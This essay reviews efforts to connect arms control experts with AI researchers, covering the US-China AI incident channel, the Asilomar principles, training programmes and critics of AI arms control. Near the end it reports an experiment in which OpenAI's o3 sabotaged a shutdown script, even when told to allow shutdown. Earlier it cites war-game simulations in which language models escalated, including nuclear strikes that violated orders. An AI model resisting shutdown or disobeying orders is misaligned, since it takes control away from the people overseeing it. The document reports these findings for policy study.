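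Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent, and the agent damages computers at a Chinese port. The company would have to notice and tell the US government. An official would then have to decide whether to warn Beijing, perhaps within hours and with incomplete records. Someone in Beijing would have to answer, confirm that the message was genuine, and judge whether the damage was accidental or an attack. AI researchers could tell both governments which records would show that nobody had ordered the agent to attack. Arms control experts could advise on how much of that evidence a suspicious government would need to see, and how much an American agency would refuse to share.

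China may not answer a hotline call. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese armed forces refused one from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Some researchers cited by Shoker and colleagues thought the Chinese armed forces saw measures such as hotlines as a disadvantage because they make risky behaviour seem normal. Another thought Chinese officers try above all to avoid blame for a mistake. On either explanation, a better hotline would not help. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before a crisis.

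The two governments use different names for the technology. The American statement refers to a channel for "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use this term. But *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, refers to "AI-related incidents". The two sides probably mean the same thing, but if an ordinary targeting program malfunctioned, an American official who wanted to stay silent could say the channel didn't apply because the program was not superintelligent.

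In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would advance when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, which is similar to the workshop's seventh measure. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue that month.

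After the meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The second version would allow a drone to choose its own target in a small operation. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed on a narrower but clearer statement that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement explains how one side could tell whether the other was complying.

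Most officials who speak publicly about the channel work on economic policy, and the talks grew out of trade negotiations. That origin helps because the two governments were already meeting often about tariffs. But Treasury and commerce officials do not usually handle military crises or test AI models, so arms control experts and AI researchers would both have something to teach them.

### The Washington roundtable

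The second meeting took place in Washington on 10 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by atomic scientists in 1945, organised it with the Future of Life Institute, which funded it. More than 60 people came from government, think tanks, universities, industry and philanthropy. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Congressman Don Bacon, a Republican, gave their views, and Ankit Panda and Austin Long wrote background papers.

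The participants identified eight areas in which armed forces could use AI in their nuclear work: weapons research, monitoring, advice to leaders, planning, communications, maintenance, managing forces and directing them. They considered research one of the less risky areas and thought that advice to leaders could be extremely dangerous. One panellist defended slow diplomacy because the time it takes people to pass messages can calm a crisis. The Pentagon, by contrast, wants AI partly because it speeds up decisions. An engineer may consider it a clear improvement to cut the time between a warning and a recommendation from ten minutes to one, while a nuclear specialist may worry about losing nine minutes in which someone could have discovered a false alarm.

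According to the federation, several speakers described a "translation problem" between communities that do not yet share "language, assumptions, or incentives". Policymakers often know too little about current models to write precise rules, and AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations well enough to predict how their systems would behave in a crisis. This evidence comes only from the impressions of people who attended one meeting. The federation gives their sectors but not their professions, so it is hard to tell how many had built a model or worked in nuclear command. Still, the two fields use words such as "verification" and "safeguards" differently, which fits the attendees' impressions.

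The two communities lack a shared language, shared assumptions and shared incentives, and each gap needs a different remedy. A glossary would help with language. Assumptions are harder to change, but an engineer who takes part in a simulated nuclear alert may learn why officers value delay. Better communication does little about incentives, since a company still earns more by releasing a model early and an official still risks a career by revealing a secret. The Pentagon and Anthropic, for example, seem to have understood each other quite well in their dispute, but they wanted different things. The federation's report, published in March, cites that dispute as a lesson in what happens when industry and government are not aligned.

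The federation proposed channels through which the government, AI developers, military operators, national laboratories and outside experts could exchange information:

- reports of incidents
- technical briefings
- joint red-teaming
- regular track 1.5 and track 2 dialogues
- more routine contact between policy staff and the people who build or deploy advanced systems

The channels would help explain a model's behaviour in terms policymakers can use, and allied countries would take part from the start. The federation offered these as options for discussion, which participants had not necessarily endorsed. It did not specify which agency would run the channels or who would pay for them.

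The 2023 workshop had also listed incident reports and joint red-teaming. They probably came up again both because governments and companies had done too little about them and because any group of experts would soon think of them. The roundtable's more original advice was to specify which AI system is being discussed, what it would do and which decisions people would keep. Participants found debates about "AI and nuclear weapons" unproductive without those details. They also wanted to test people and AI systems together, because a model can be excellent at one task and unexpectedly poor at the next.

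The federation planned to end its series of events on AI and global risks with a summit in May 2026.

### Who spoke at Asilomar

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies held the third and largest meeting on 8 and 9 April 2026 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to the centre's *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026), more than 100 people attended, including staff of AI companies, American national laboratories and several foreign ministries. George C. Lee II, a graduate of the centre's parent college, Middlebury, paid for the meeting and is presumably the George Lee of Goldman Sachs who spoke on one of the panels.

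The conference programme, *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), names 42 speakers and moderators. By employer, they divide as follows:

| Employer | Speakers and moderators |
|---|---|
| The James Martin Center and other parts of Middlebury | 16 |
| Other universities | 9 |
| Think tanks and other nonprofit groups | 7 |
| AI companies | 2 |
| American national laboratories | 2 |
| Government ministries and agencies | 2 |
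| Other companies | 2 |
| United Nations | 1 |
| Independent | 1 |

The government speakers came from the Swiss foreign ministry and a South Korean nuclear control agency. Several other speakers had held senior posts in the American government, so counting only the government speakers understates how much government experience the group had.

Only two of the 42 speakers at Asilomar came from AI companies. They were Richard Johnson of OpenAI, a former deputy assistant secretary of defence, and Paige Kunkle of Google DeepMind, whose job title is not on the programme. Other company staff attended without speaking, and some of them may have been machine learning researchers, but nobody on the programme can be identified as someone who trains frontier models. In 2023, ten of the 23 authors had come from AI companies. Authors and speakers are not quite comparable, but the difference is large enough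 to suggest that the companies had a much smaller role at Asilomar.

The sessions covered how AI might help states or terrorists obtain nuclear and biological weapons, how companies could improve red-teaming, and how AI might escalate a crisis. Some participants demonstrated AI tools for detecting weapons programmes and for simulating negotiations under the Nonproliferation Treaty. One question on the agenda was whether anyone could imagine an AI "with a conscience".

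Some people worry mainly that AI could wipe out humanity, and others that it could help a terrorist build a "bomb in a cave". Shaw and colleagues, who helped organise the conference, think that many of the risks lie between these two, and they wanted to fill that gap. AI could, for example, help a technically advanced country overcome the last obstacles to building a bomb, or convince a leader that there is a brief chance to strike first. This is a good subject for arms control experts and AI researchers to work on together, because neither group can assess such cases alone.

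### The seven Asilomar principles

On 18 June the conference secretariat published a statement, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). Its seven principles are:

1. AI must protect human survival, by strengthening the barriers to using nuclear and biological weapons and never weakening them.
2. Humans must keep meaningful control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They must be able to review and override what an AI system recommends, even when they have little time.
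3. AI governance must strengthen nonproliferation and strategic stability, including through confidence-building measures.
4. AI developers must help to anticipate risks. They should assess new abilities before releasing a model and support stronger oversight as the risks grow.
5. AI used for monitoring and verification must be responsible and ethical. People must be able to explain its findings and must remain accountable for them.
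6. AI governance must include the whole world, and measures that restrict dangerous abilities should come with efforts to reduce the reasons for wanting them.
7. AI must not enable disinformation about nuclear and biological weapons, or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

The five members of the secretariat, all connected with the James Martin Center, adopted the principles themselves. They drew on the April discussions, but the statement does not show that the other participants or their employers agreed with it. The secretariat calls the principles a first statement, which it may refine later.

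The second principle contains the strictest demand, that governments introduce new intelligence, warning and nuclear command systems only if someone has shown that they reduce the risk of nuclear use. Whoever wants a new system would have to prove this, which would be very difficult. Engineers can measure how often a warning system mistakes sunlight on clouds for a missile launch, but there are too few cases to measure how often a president would believe the mistake. Honest assessors might often conclude that nobody knows whether a system reduces the risk, and the principle would then block it. Many arms control experts would be content with that, but a defence ministry whose old warning system is wearing out might not be.

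The fifth principle could rule out some promising tools. The Chinese neural network for detecting enriched uranium works on scrambled measurements, so its answers would be hard to explain. The secretariat wants both explanations and protection for sensitive information, and inspectors will sometimes have to choose between the two.

The fourth principle matters most to AI companies, but it does not specify which tests a developer should run, what result should delay a release, or who should decide. Only the second principle comes close to a rule that someone could apply, judged by the Washington roundtable's standard of naming the system, its task and the human role. Because only the secretariat adopted the principles, they did not need to start out vague, as principles often do to win wide support.

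### The comparison with Pugwash

Shaw and colleagues ask whether this is AI's "Pugwash moment" and cite the Pugwash Conferences as an inspiration. In both cases, a private donor paid for a meeting away from any capital, and the organisers hoped to influence governments before a crisis. The lack of immediate results is also consistent with the comparison, because American physicists had been arguing with their Soviet colleagues about missile defence for about eight years before the ABM Treaty.

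Senior members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences came to the first Pugwash meeting, but none of the 42 people on the Asilomar programme worked for a Chinese or Russian institution. In a session on international perspectives, Graham Webster of Stanford covered China, and Rose Gottemoeller, also at Stanford, covered Europe and Russia. They know these countries well, but they could not report back to Beijing or Moscow or speak from inside the debates there. Chinese or Russian diplomats may have been among the unnamed participants from foreign ministries, though the organisers do not mention any. Going by the public record, the participants were Americans and citizens of friendly countries. Such a meeting is useful for agreeing on a common position but not for learning what a rival would accept.

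The physicists at Pugwash could calculate the effects of nuclear weapons themselves. Most of the Asilomar speakers were specialists in weapons and policy who could judge what a dangerous ability would mean for security, but had to rely on a few colleagues and company representatives to tell them whether models had it.

The organisers also took the Asilomar conference of 1975 as a model, which is an even more demanding comparison. Biologists had paused some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and they met there to decide how to resume safely. They agreed on precautions for their own laboratories, and American government guidelines followed in 1976. Few of the people at Asilomar in 2026 could have changed how a company trains or releases an AI model, and the two speakers from AI companies probably could not have done so alone.

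The James Martin Center plans to hold a second conference in April 2027 with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, whose director, Robin Geiss, gave the main speech in 2026, and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which was involved in the 2023 workshop. Shaw and colleagues want to include people who are not yet convinced that nuclear and biological restraint is their responsibility, and more participants from outside the richest Western countries. A UN institute should find it easier than an American centre to invite Chinese and Russian experts. The comparison with Pugwash will be much stronger if some of them attend, along with researchers who train models.

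### Effects on decisions

There is no public evidence that any of the three meetings changed a decision by a government or a company. The most plausible example is the US-Chinese incident channel, which resembles the first two measures from 2023. But the idea could also have come from the well-known Cold War hotline, or from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who proposed an international agreement on incidents with autonomous military systems in January 2021. The 2023 workshop may have helped spread the idea among officials, but none appears to have said so.

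Trump and Xi's agreement on military AI is just as hard to attribute to the 2026 meetings. The agreement resembles the second Asilomar principle and the roundtable's call for limits on AI in nuclear decisions. But the two governments had already agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in 2024, so they did not need a conference to suggest the idea.

On 7 April, the day before the Asilomar conference, Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argues that such restraint should not depend on one company's judgement. It proposes a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts decide together which new abilities need closer study or limits. Anthropic's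 decision supports the paper's argument that companies usually learn of a danger first. But it also shows that a company can act quickly alone, and a forum that took months to reach a view would be of little use to a developer with a finished model.

Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and a number of states have endorsed the need for a continuing Asilomar process, but do not name the companies or states. Endorsing more meetings requires very little of a company. If a named company accepted a test that could delay its next model, that would be better evidence that the process works, because the company would be risking much more.

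The meetings have had a clearer effect on who knows whom. Andrew Reddie of the Berkeley lab co-wrote the 2023 proceedings, spoke at Asilomar, and works at one of the hosts of the 2027 conference. Robert Trager and Miles Brundage, who also co-wrote the proceedings, later helped write the Oxford report on verifying AI agreements, as did Yanliang Pan of the Asilomar secretariat. Sylvia Mishra of the Institute for Security and Technology spoke at Asilomar in April and was writing about the US-Chinese channel by September. Some of them would probably have met anyway, since the field is small. They could become the core of an epistemic community that covers both arms control and AI, but so far the group has many more policy researchers than people who build AI models.

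## Proposals for lasting collaboration

Fujimoto and Benz wrote for people who build AI models, few of whom took part in these workshops. They published their 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting a new result. The conference's listing has an earlier title, *AI Researchers Must Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The published title has "Must Help Lead" instead. This more modest claim is sensible because few AI researchers have negotiated with a hostile government.

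### What Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to study

AI models are less predictable than the missiles covered by past treaties. A government that relies on a model for military advice may not know what it will recommend in a crisis, so the government can't be sure of keeping its promises. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five language models made decisions for imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that violated orders. Both studies used simulated games and models that are now out of date, so they show what could go wrong but don't establish how a real military system would behave.

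The first part of the research agenda is verification. Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to work out which parts of a military AI system (weights, code, training data or logs) rivals could inspect without learning too much. They also suggest limiting only the compute used for military AI, without restricting civilian developers. This proposal depends on the hypothesis, which they want others to test, that extra compute increases risk more predictably in military systems than in AI generally.

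The hypothesis is doubtful for small weapons. An image-recognition network of a kind common ten years ago takes about 10¹⁸ operations to train, and a single modern chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could finish that in under an hour. A limit on compute would therefore not stop drones from recognising tanks. The hypothesis is more plausible for systems that advise commanders, which use large language models, but companies usually train those models for civilian customers before an armed force adapts them, so a limit that covered only military training would miss most of the training.

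The second part concerns cooperation between enemies. AI researchers already study how several agents with different goals can reach stable agreements, and Fujimoto and Benz want them to apply this work to arms control, for example by simulating negotiations among many parties. They also suggest that AI models could join diplomats and officers in epistemic communities. Their evidence that models deceive and escalate is a reason to be cautious about this. It would be safer to start by having models search for compromises and human negotiators check them.

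Finally, they propose studies that follow the same organisation over time, to detect whether officers are gradually losing control to machines without anyone having decided that they should. If officers overrule an AI system's advice 20 percent of the time in its first month but only 1 percent after two years, the system may have improved, or the officers may have stopped checking. Researchers could find out which by inserting deliberately bad advice into exercises and counting how often officers catch it. The method is cheap, but an armed force would have to give the researchers access.

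Fujimoto and Benz give no budget or timetable, but they consider several objections: that inspections expose a country's weaknesses, that arms control can make war likelier by upsetting a balance of power, and that it can't change conflicting interests. They concede that the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, because private companies, widely available know-how and dual-use research make inspections difficult. They expect military AI to be harder still. They answer that these obstacles make the risks more urgent. That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't mean the research will succeed.

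### Conferences and academic credit

Fujimoto and Benz also call for places where experts from many disciplines can meet. They mention the Pugwash conferences and a suggestion by Bommasani (2025) that leading AI conferences should develop a consensus on policy, perhaps on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments approve that panel's main summaries line by line, so they find it hard to disown the results. But its full assessments take five years or more, and by then any finding about a particular AI model would be useless.

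A conference track on arms control would be quicker to set up and would address the career problem directly. Promotion in machine learning depends heavily on papers at a few conferences. Fujimoto and Benz's paper appeared in the proceedings of one of them, so it should help an AI researcher's career more than an article in an arms control magazine would. The track would need little extra money, but its organisers would have to find reviewers from both fields. For instance, Fujimoto and Benz offer Mutual Assured AI Malfunction as a prominent example of military AI arms control, but many arms control experts would object that a threat of sabotage is deterrence and that nobody has agreed to limit anything.

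Some technical policy conferences already draw large audiences. FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026) describes a March 2026 meeting in Washington attended by more than 200 policymakers, researchers and technologists, up from about 150 a year earlier. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, organised it with three think tanks. In one talk, Ben Bucknall of Oxford asked how users can know which version of a model is answering them, since a company can change it without notice. Warhead inspectors have much the same problem when an object leaves their sight. However, none of the talks FAR.AI summarises dealt with a weapons treaty, so an arms control expert who attended would have had to make that connection alone.

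### The proposed exchange of verification experts

Panda and McKeon proposed their "expert verification exchange" in September 2026. They want it to help turn good technical work into diplomatic agreements and lasting institutions, which they call "an inherently human problem". The exchange would most obviously benefit AI researchers who have read about inspections but never met an inspector.

The exchange does not appear to have begun by early December 2026. According to the essay's opening note, McKeon was preparing a new project, probably the exchange or something close to it. McKeon has been a programme officer at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that pays for much of the training in this area, and so knows how to get such a project funded.

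The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a good model, because the American and Soviet scientists learned more about each other's doubts by comparing measurements than they would have in a seminar. An AI version could test ways to verify one small training run. AI researchers would design the checks, arms control experts would write the inspection rules, and a third team would try to cheat. The main costs would be a few months of salaries and a modest number of chips.

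Part of the necessary technology exists. Lawfare describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools. Each organisation could inspect the code before it ran on private data from more than one of them. All three wanted the demonstration to work, so an exchange with a participant determined to cheat would be a harder test.

### Courses for nuclear specialists and AI students

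Training for nuclear specialists is further along. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology announced a mid-career course, supported by a $400,000 grant from the Carnegie Corporation (*IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator*, 2026). Participants keep their jobs, so their employers don't have to spare them for a year. They spend five days with AI developers in the San Francisco Bay Area, attend monthly online seminars and work in small groups on policy tools.

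The institute accepted 26 of more than 100 applicants, according to its *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026). If the whole grant went on this group, each place cost about $15,000. Fourteen of the 26 worked for the US government or armed forces, including four on the Joint Staff, which advises the president's top military officer. Another four worked at nuclear weapons laboratories or plants, one came from NATO and one from the UN. One of the participants works at the State Department's National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges official notifications with other governments. That experience would be useful for the new US-Chinese channel on AI incidents.

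The course teaches nuclear specialists about AI but does not teach AI researchers about arms control. None of the participants works for an AI company or a computer science department, though they meet AI developers in California. The institute preferred applicants from the United States and friendly countries for the first year, so the course does not yet connect specialists from rival countries either.

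Mishra's *On the Ground in Silicon Valley* (2026) and Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* (2026) discuss the California week, held in July. Murphy concluded that AI developers and nuclear policymakers urgently need to understand each other's subjects. Both writers work for the institute, so these are organisers' impressions, and no independent evaluation seems to exist. The institute could get one cheaply by asking participants and unsuccessful applicants the same questions a year later, such as what a company's safety report leaves unproved and whether they have consulted an AI researcher at work. It is already taking applications for 2027 (*Call for Applications*, 2026).

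The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute have focused on future AI researchers. With European Union funding, they have run short courses for science and engineering students and produced a handbook on responsible AI innovation. These explain how civilian AI research can threaten international security, for example when a tool for finding medicines also finds poisons. They reach people before they have chosen an employer or formed a view of military work. But the courses have been small, and it is not known whether any of the students went on to work with arms control experts.

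Industry has a separate forum, the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, which the UN Institute for Disarmament Research started with Microsoft in 2024. The roundtable brings company staff together with officials and academics from several regions. But it mostly discusses principles for military AI, and a company lawyer can take part in those discussions without learning how an inspection works.

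### Fellowships and university posts

A fellowship pays someone to work in another profession for a year or so. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body for nuclear scientists and engineers, sends members to work in Congress from January to December, according to Nuclear News' *ANS Congressional Fellowship program seeks 2027 applicants* (2026). The society's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* reports that one fellow, Woosley, helped Senator Chris Coons introduce a bill on nuclear energy exports that became law that December. One technical person in the right office can apparently be useful, though a senator would have had other staff to draft the bill.

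Similar programmes exist for AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduces fellows working on subjects such as how the government should evaluate frontier models and how to train an AI safety workforce. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists Yvette Bourcicot, who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on AI-enabled weapons, represented the United States in UN weapons talks, and worked at Facebook and Airbnb. Careers like hers show that people can move between arms control and the technology industry, but those who do are mostly lawyers and policy specialists. Nobody has shown that fellowships produce many machine learning engineers who can draft a treaty.

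Universities offer longer posts, but most are still temporary. In 2025, the fifth year of its programme, the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation took on four new fellows in technology and security. *IGCC Postdoc Dominic Brennan Talks Nuclear Reactors, Algorithms, and Emissions* (Brennan, 2025) describes how one of them moved to policy research after a doctorate in nuclear engineering. In early 2026, a newsletter from EUNPD, a European network of disarmament institutes, advertised a doctoral post at Uppsala University that could cover advanced AI in disarmament and verification. The centre there combines physics, policy and peace research, and the student would be based in the peace research department.

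A joint post with a computer science department would go further, because a machine learning professor could then supervise the student and vouch for the work. However, each department might judge the person in the post for promotion by its own standards and regard half of their work as irrelevant. A university could avoid this by agreeing at the start which journals and conferences count, and by appointing one promotion committee with members from both departments.

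### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

Fellows leave after a year or two, but for almost four decades the United States had an agency whose permanent staff worked on arms control. President Kennedy signed the law creating the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September 1961. Its director advised the president as well as the secretary of state, and its staff prepared negotiations, paid for outside research and studied how to verify agreements. The staff played a large part in negotiating the Nonproliferation Treaty. From the mid-1970s, the agency helped write statements for Congress on how new weapons would affect arms control.

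The agency could therefore give scientists a career in arms control. Its visiting scholars' programme, named after its first director, William Foster, also brought in academics for about a year. In its final years the agency had roughly 250 employees and a budget of around $40 million a year, perhaps $80 million in today's money. That is a small budget for a government agency, but it is more than the foundations' combined annual giving to nuclear policy.

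The agency's independence had limits. After Senate critics attacked the 1972 agreements with the Soviet Union, the Nixon administration removed much of the agency's senior staff and cut its budget by about a third. In 1999 the government merged it into the State Department, partly because Senator Jesse Helms had campaigned to abolish it. Supporters argued that arms control would have more influence inside a powerful department, while critics feared that it would lose experienced staff and an independent voice. Some specialists did leave in later reorganisations.

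A new agency for AI would have the same weakness, because a president who dislikes its advice can deprive it of money and staff. A quicker option would be to add arms control experts to a government AI institute, or machine learning researchers to the State Department's arms control staff. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit strong AI researchers if it gives them interesting work and access to unreleased models, although its staff test models rather than negotiate treaties.

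### Security clearances and research funds

AI researchers who advise on nuclear command or weapons design need security clearances, and getting a high-level one can take most of a year. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets American universities and some nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years, extendable to four, while the staff keep their jobs. It does not cover for-profit companies, where many frontier AI researchers work. The government could clear a small reserve of researchers in advance and call on them for a few weeks a year, much as physicists in the JASON advisory group spent their summers advising it. Some researchers would refuse because a clearance can restrict what they publish and where they travel.

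Foundations have begun to fund joint research. In April 2025 a consortium of foundations promised $10.2 million over two years for work on nuclear risks, including those that new technologies complicate, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). Carnegie Corporation of New York later announced grants of $300,000 to $800,000 each for 20 organisations, eight of them chosen through the consortium's call for proposals. A grant in the middle of that range could pay two or three researchers for about a year. It could start a collaboration like the one at Princeton, but the seismologists' network needed decades of support.

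A government could provide longer-term funding. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton argues that Britain should fund verification technology because it would bring economic and diplomatic influence. Britain could build on its AI Security Institute, and it is not one of the two main competitors in AI. But it is a close American ally, so China would probably want to test any British equipment itself or help develop it from the start.

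### Dodge and Hochberg's case against AI arms control

All these proposals assume that agreed limits on AI could be worth having. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject that assumption in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a security scholar and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded chip companies, so their article is also a collaboration between the two fields.

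Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat. They argue that American companies would obey the rules because American courts enforce treaties at home, while the Chinese government could let its own companies ignore them. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and with Soviet conduct in the Cold War. They also doubt that inspectors could detect cheating, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any visible change in a country's inventory.

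The Soviet Union's record on arms control treaties is mixed. It ran a huge secret biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty that had no inspections. It also built a radar in Siberia that violated the ABM Treaty, but American satellites found it and Soviet leaders eventually admitted the violation. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles with inspectors present. This is an argument for working out which AI limits can be verified and agreeing only to those.

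Dodge and Hochberg's point about who benefits is harder to answer. They believe China is behind in AI models and chips, so a rule that slows everyone helps it catch up. If American developers were six months ahead and both countries agreed to stop for a year, China could erase the lead by secretly continuing at half speed. An American who expects to win the race, and thinks winning would be safe, has good reason to refuse such a pause.

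Dodge and Hochberg themselves give a reason to doubt that winning would be safe. They describe a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when researchers told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is extremely important. But they also write that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one, which wouldn't help a country that couldn't control the better AI.

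Their objection applies with much less force to measures that slow nobody down, such as an incident channel. They would prefer that the United States use its hold over industrial inputs such as chipmaking tools, but that also requires verification, and they admit that such controls need enforcement. At FAR.AI's conference, Congressman Bill Foster described one remedy, a bill supporting chips that can prove their location cryptographically. Inspectors checking a treaty could use the same technology, so an opponent of AI treaties has a reason to fund some of the research that treaty verification needs.

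They also cite President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s as a warning. It shared civilian nuclear technology under international supervision, and some of the equipment and trained people later contributed to weapons programmes. An exchange of experts carries a similar risk, because no agreement can make visitors forget what they learn. The organisers would have to confine joint work with rivals to subjects such as sensors and secure logs, and leave out anything that shows how to build a stronger model.

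### Whether governments want agreements

Other sceptics would welcome limits on AI but think that governments don't want them and that training more experts would therefore change little. Much of the evidence supports this view. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes nuclear-armed states investing in deterrence instead of cooperation. The United States is building a large missile defence, and France plans a bigger arsenal. Even Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to verification are political.

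Harack and colleagues reply that work on verification can change what is politically possible by making agreements cheaper and less likely to expose a country's secrets. In a hypothetical example, two rivals each gain 3 units if both keep an agreement. A state that cheats gains 5 if nobody notices and 1 if its rival catches it in time. If the chance of being caught is p, cheating is worth 5(1 − p) + p on average, which is less than 3 once p is above 50 percent. Better instruments that raised p from 40 to 60 percent would therefore make keeping the agreement the better choice.

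Suppose one government thinks that a secret lead in AI would be worth 21 units instead of 5. Inspectors would then need more than a 90 percent chance of catching a violation, which may be unachievable. Engineers can raise the chance of detection but have little influence on how much a government values a lead. Verification research is therefore most useful when governments are already close to wanting a deal. Nobody can predict when that will be, and the experts will need years to prepare.

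Perry World House is looking for smaller opportunities for agreement. It thinks AI in nuclear forces may offer more room for agreement than AI or nuclear forces alone, because worries about AI have already led to modest progress outside traditional treaties. In November 2026 it announced a project to find measures that Beijing and different political leaders in Washington might accept. If Perry World House asks Chinese experts early which measures they would reject, AI researchers could avoid spending years on tools for an agreement nobody will sign.

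### Company influence

AI companies could bias joint work because they would profit from weak limits or limits that hurt their competitors. Researchers cannot simply exclude them, since the companies own the most capable models and employ many of the people who understand them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they choose. This is overstated, because government bodies such as the National Nuclear Security Administration have also tested models, though those tests depended on the company's cooperation.

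The federation wants an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Evaluators who don't depend on the company whose models they evaluate for payment can give it bad news without risking their income. The same arrangement would suit research on arms control. Companies could pay into a common fund without choosing who receives the money, and staff on loan from the companies could explain how their models work but leave the final judgement to others.

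Independent funding would not be enough without access. A company could still withhold a model or delete the most useful evidence from a report, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. Any lasting programme would need an agreement, signed before work starts, on what researchers may see and publish and who decides when the two sides disagree. Arms control negotiators have long experience of writing such agreements.
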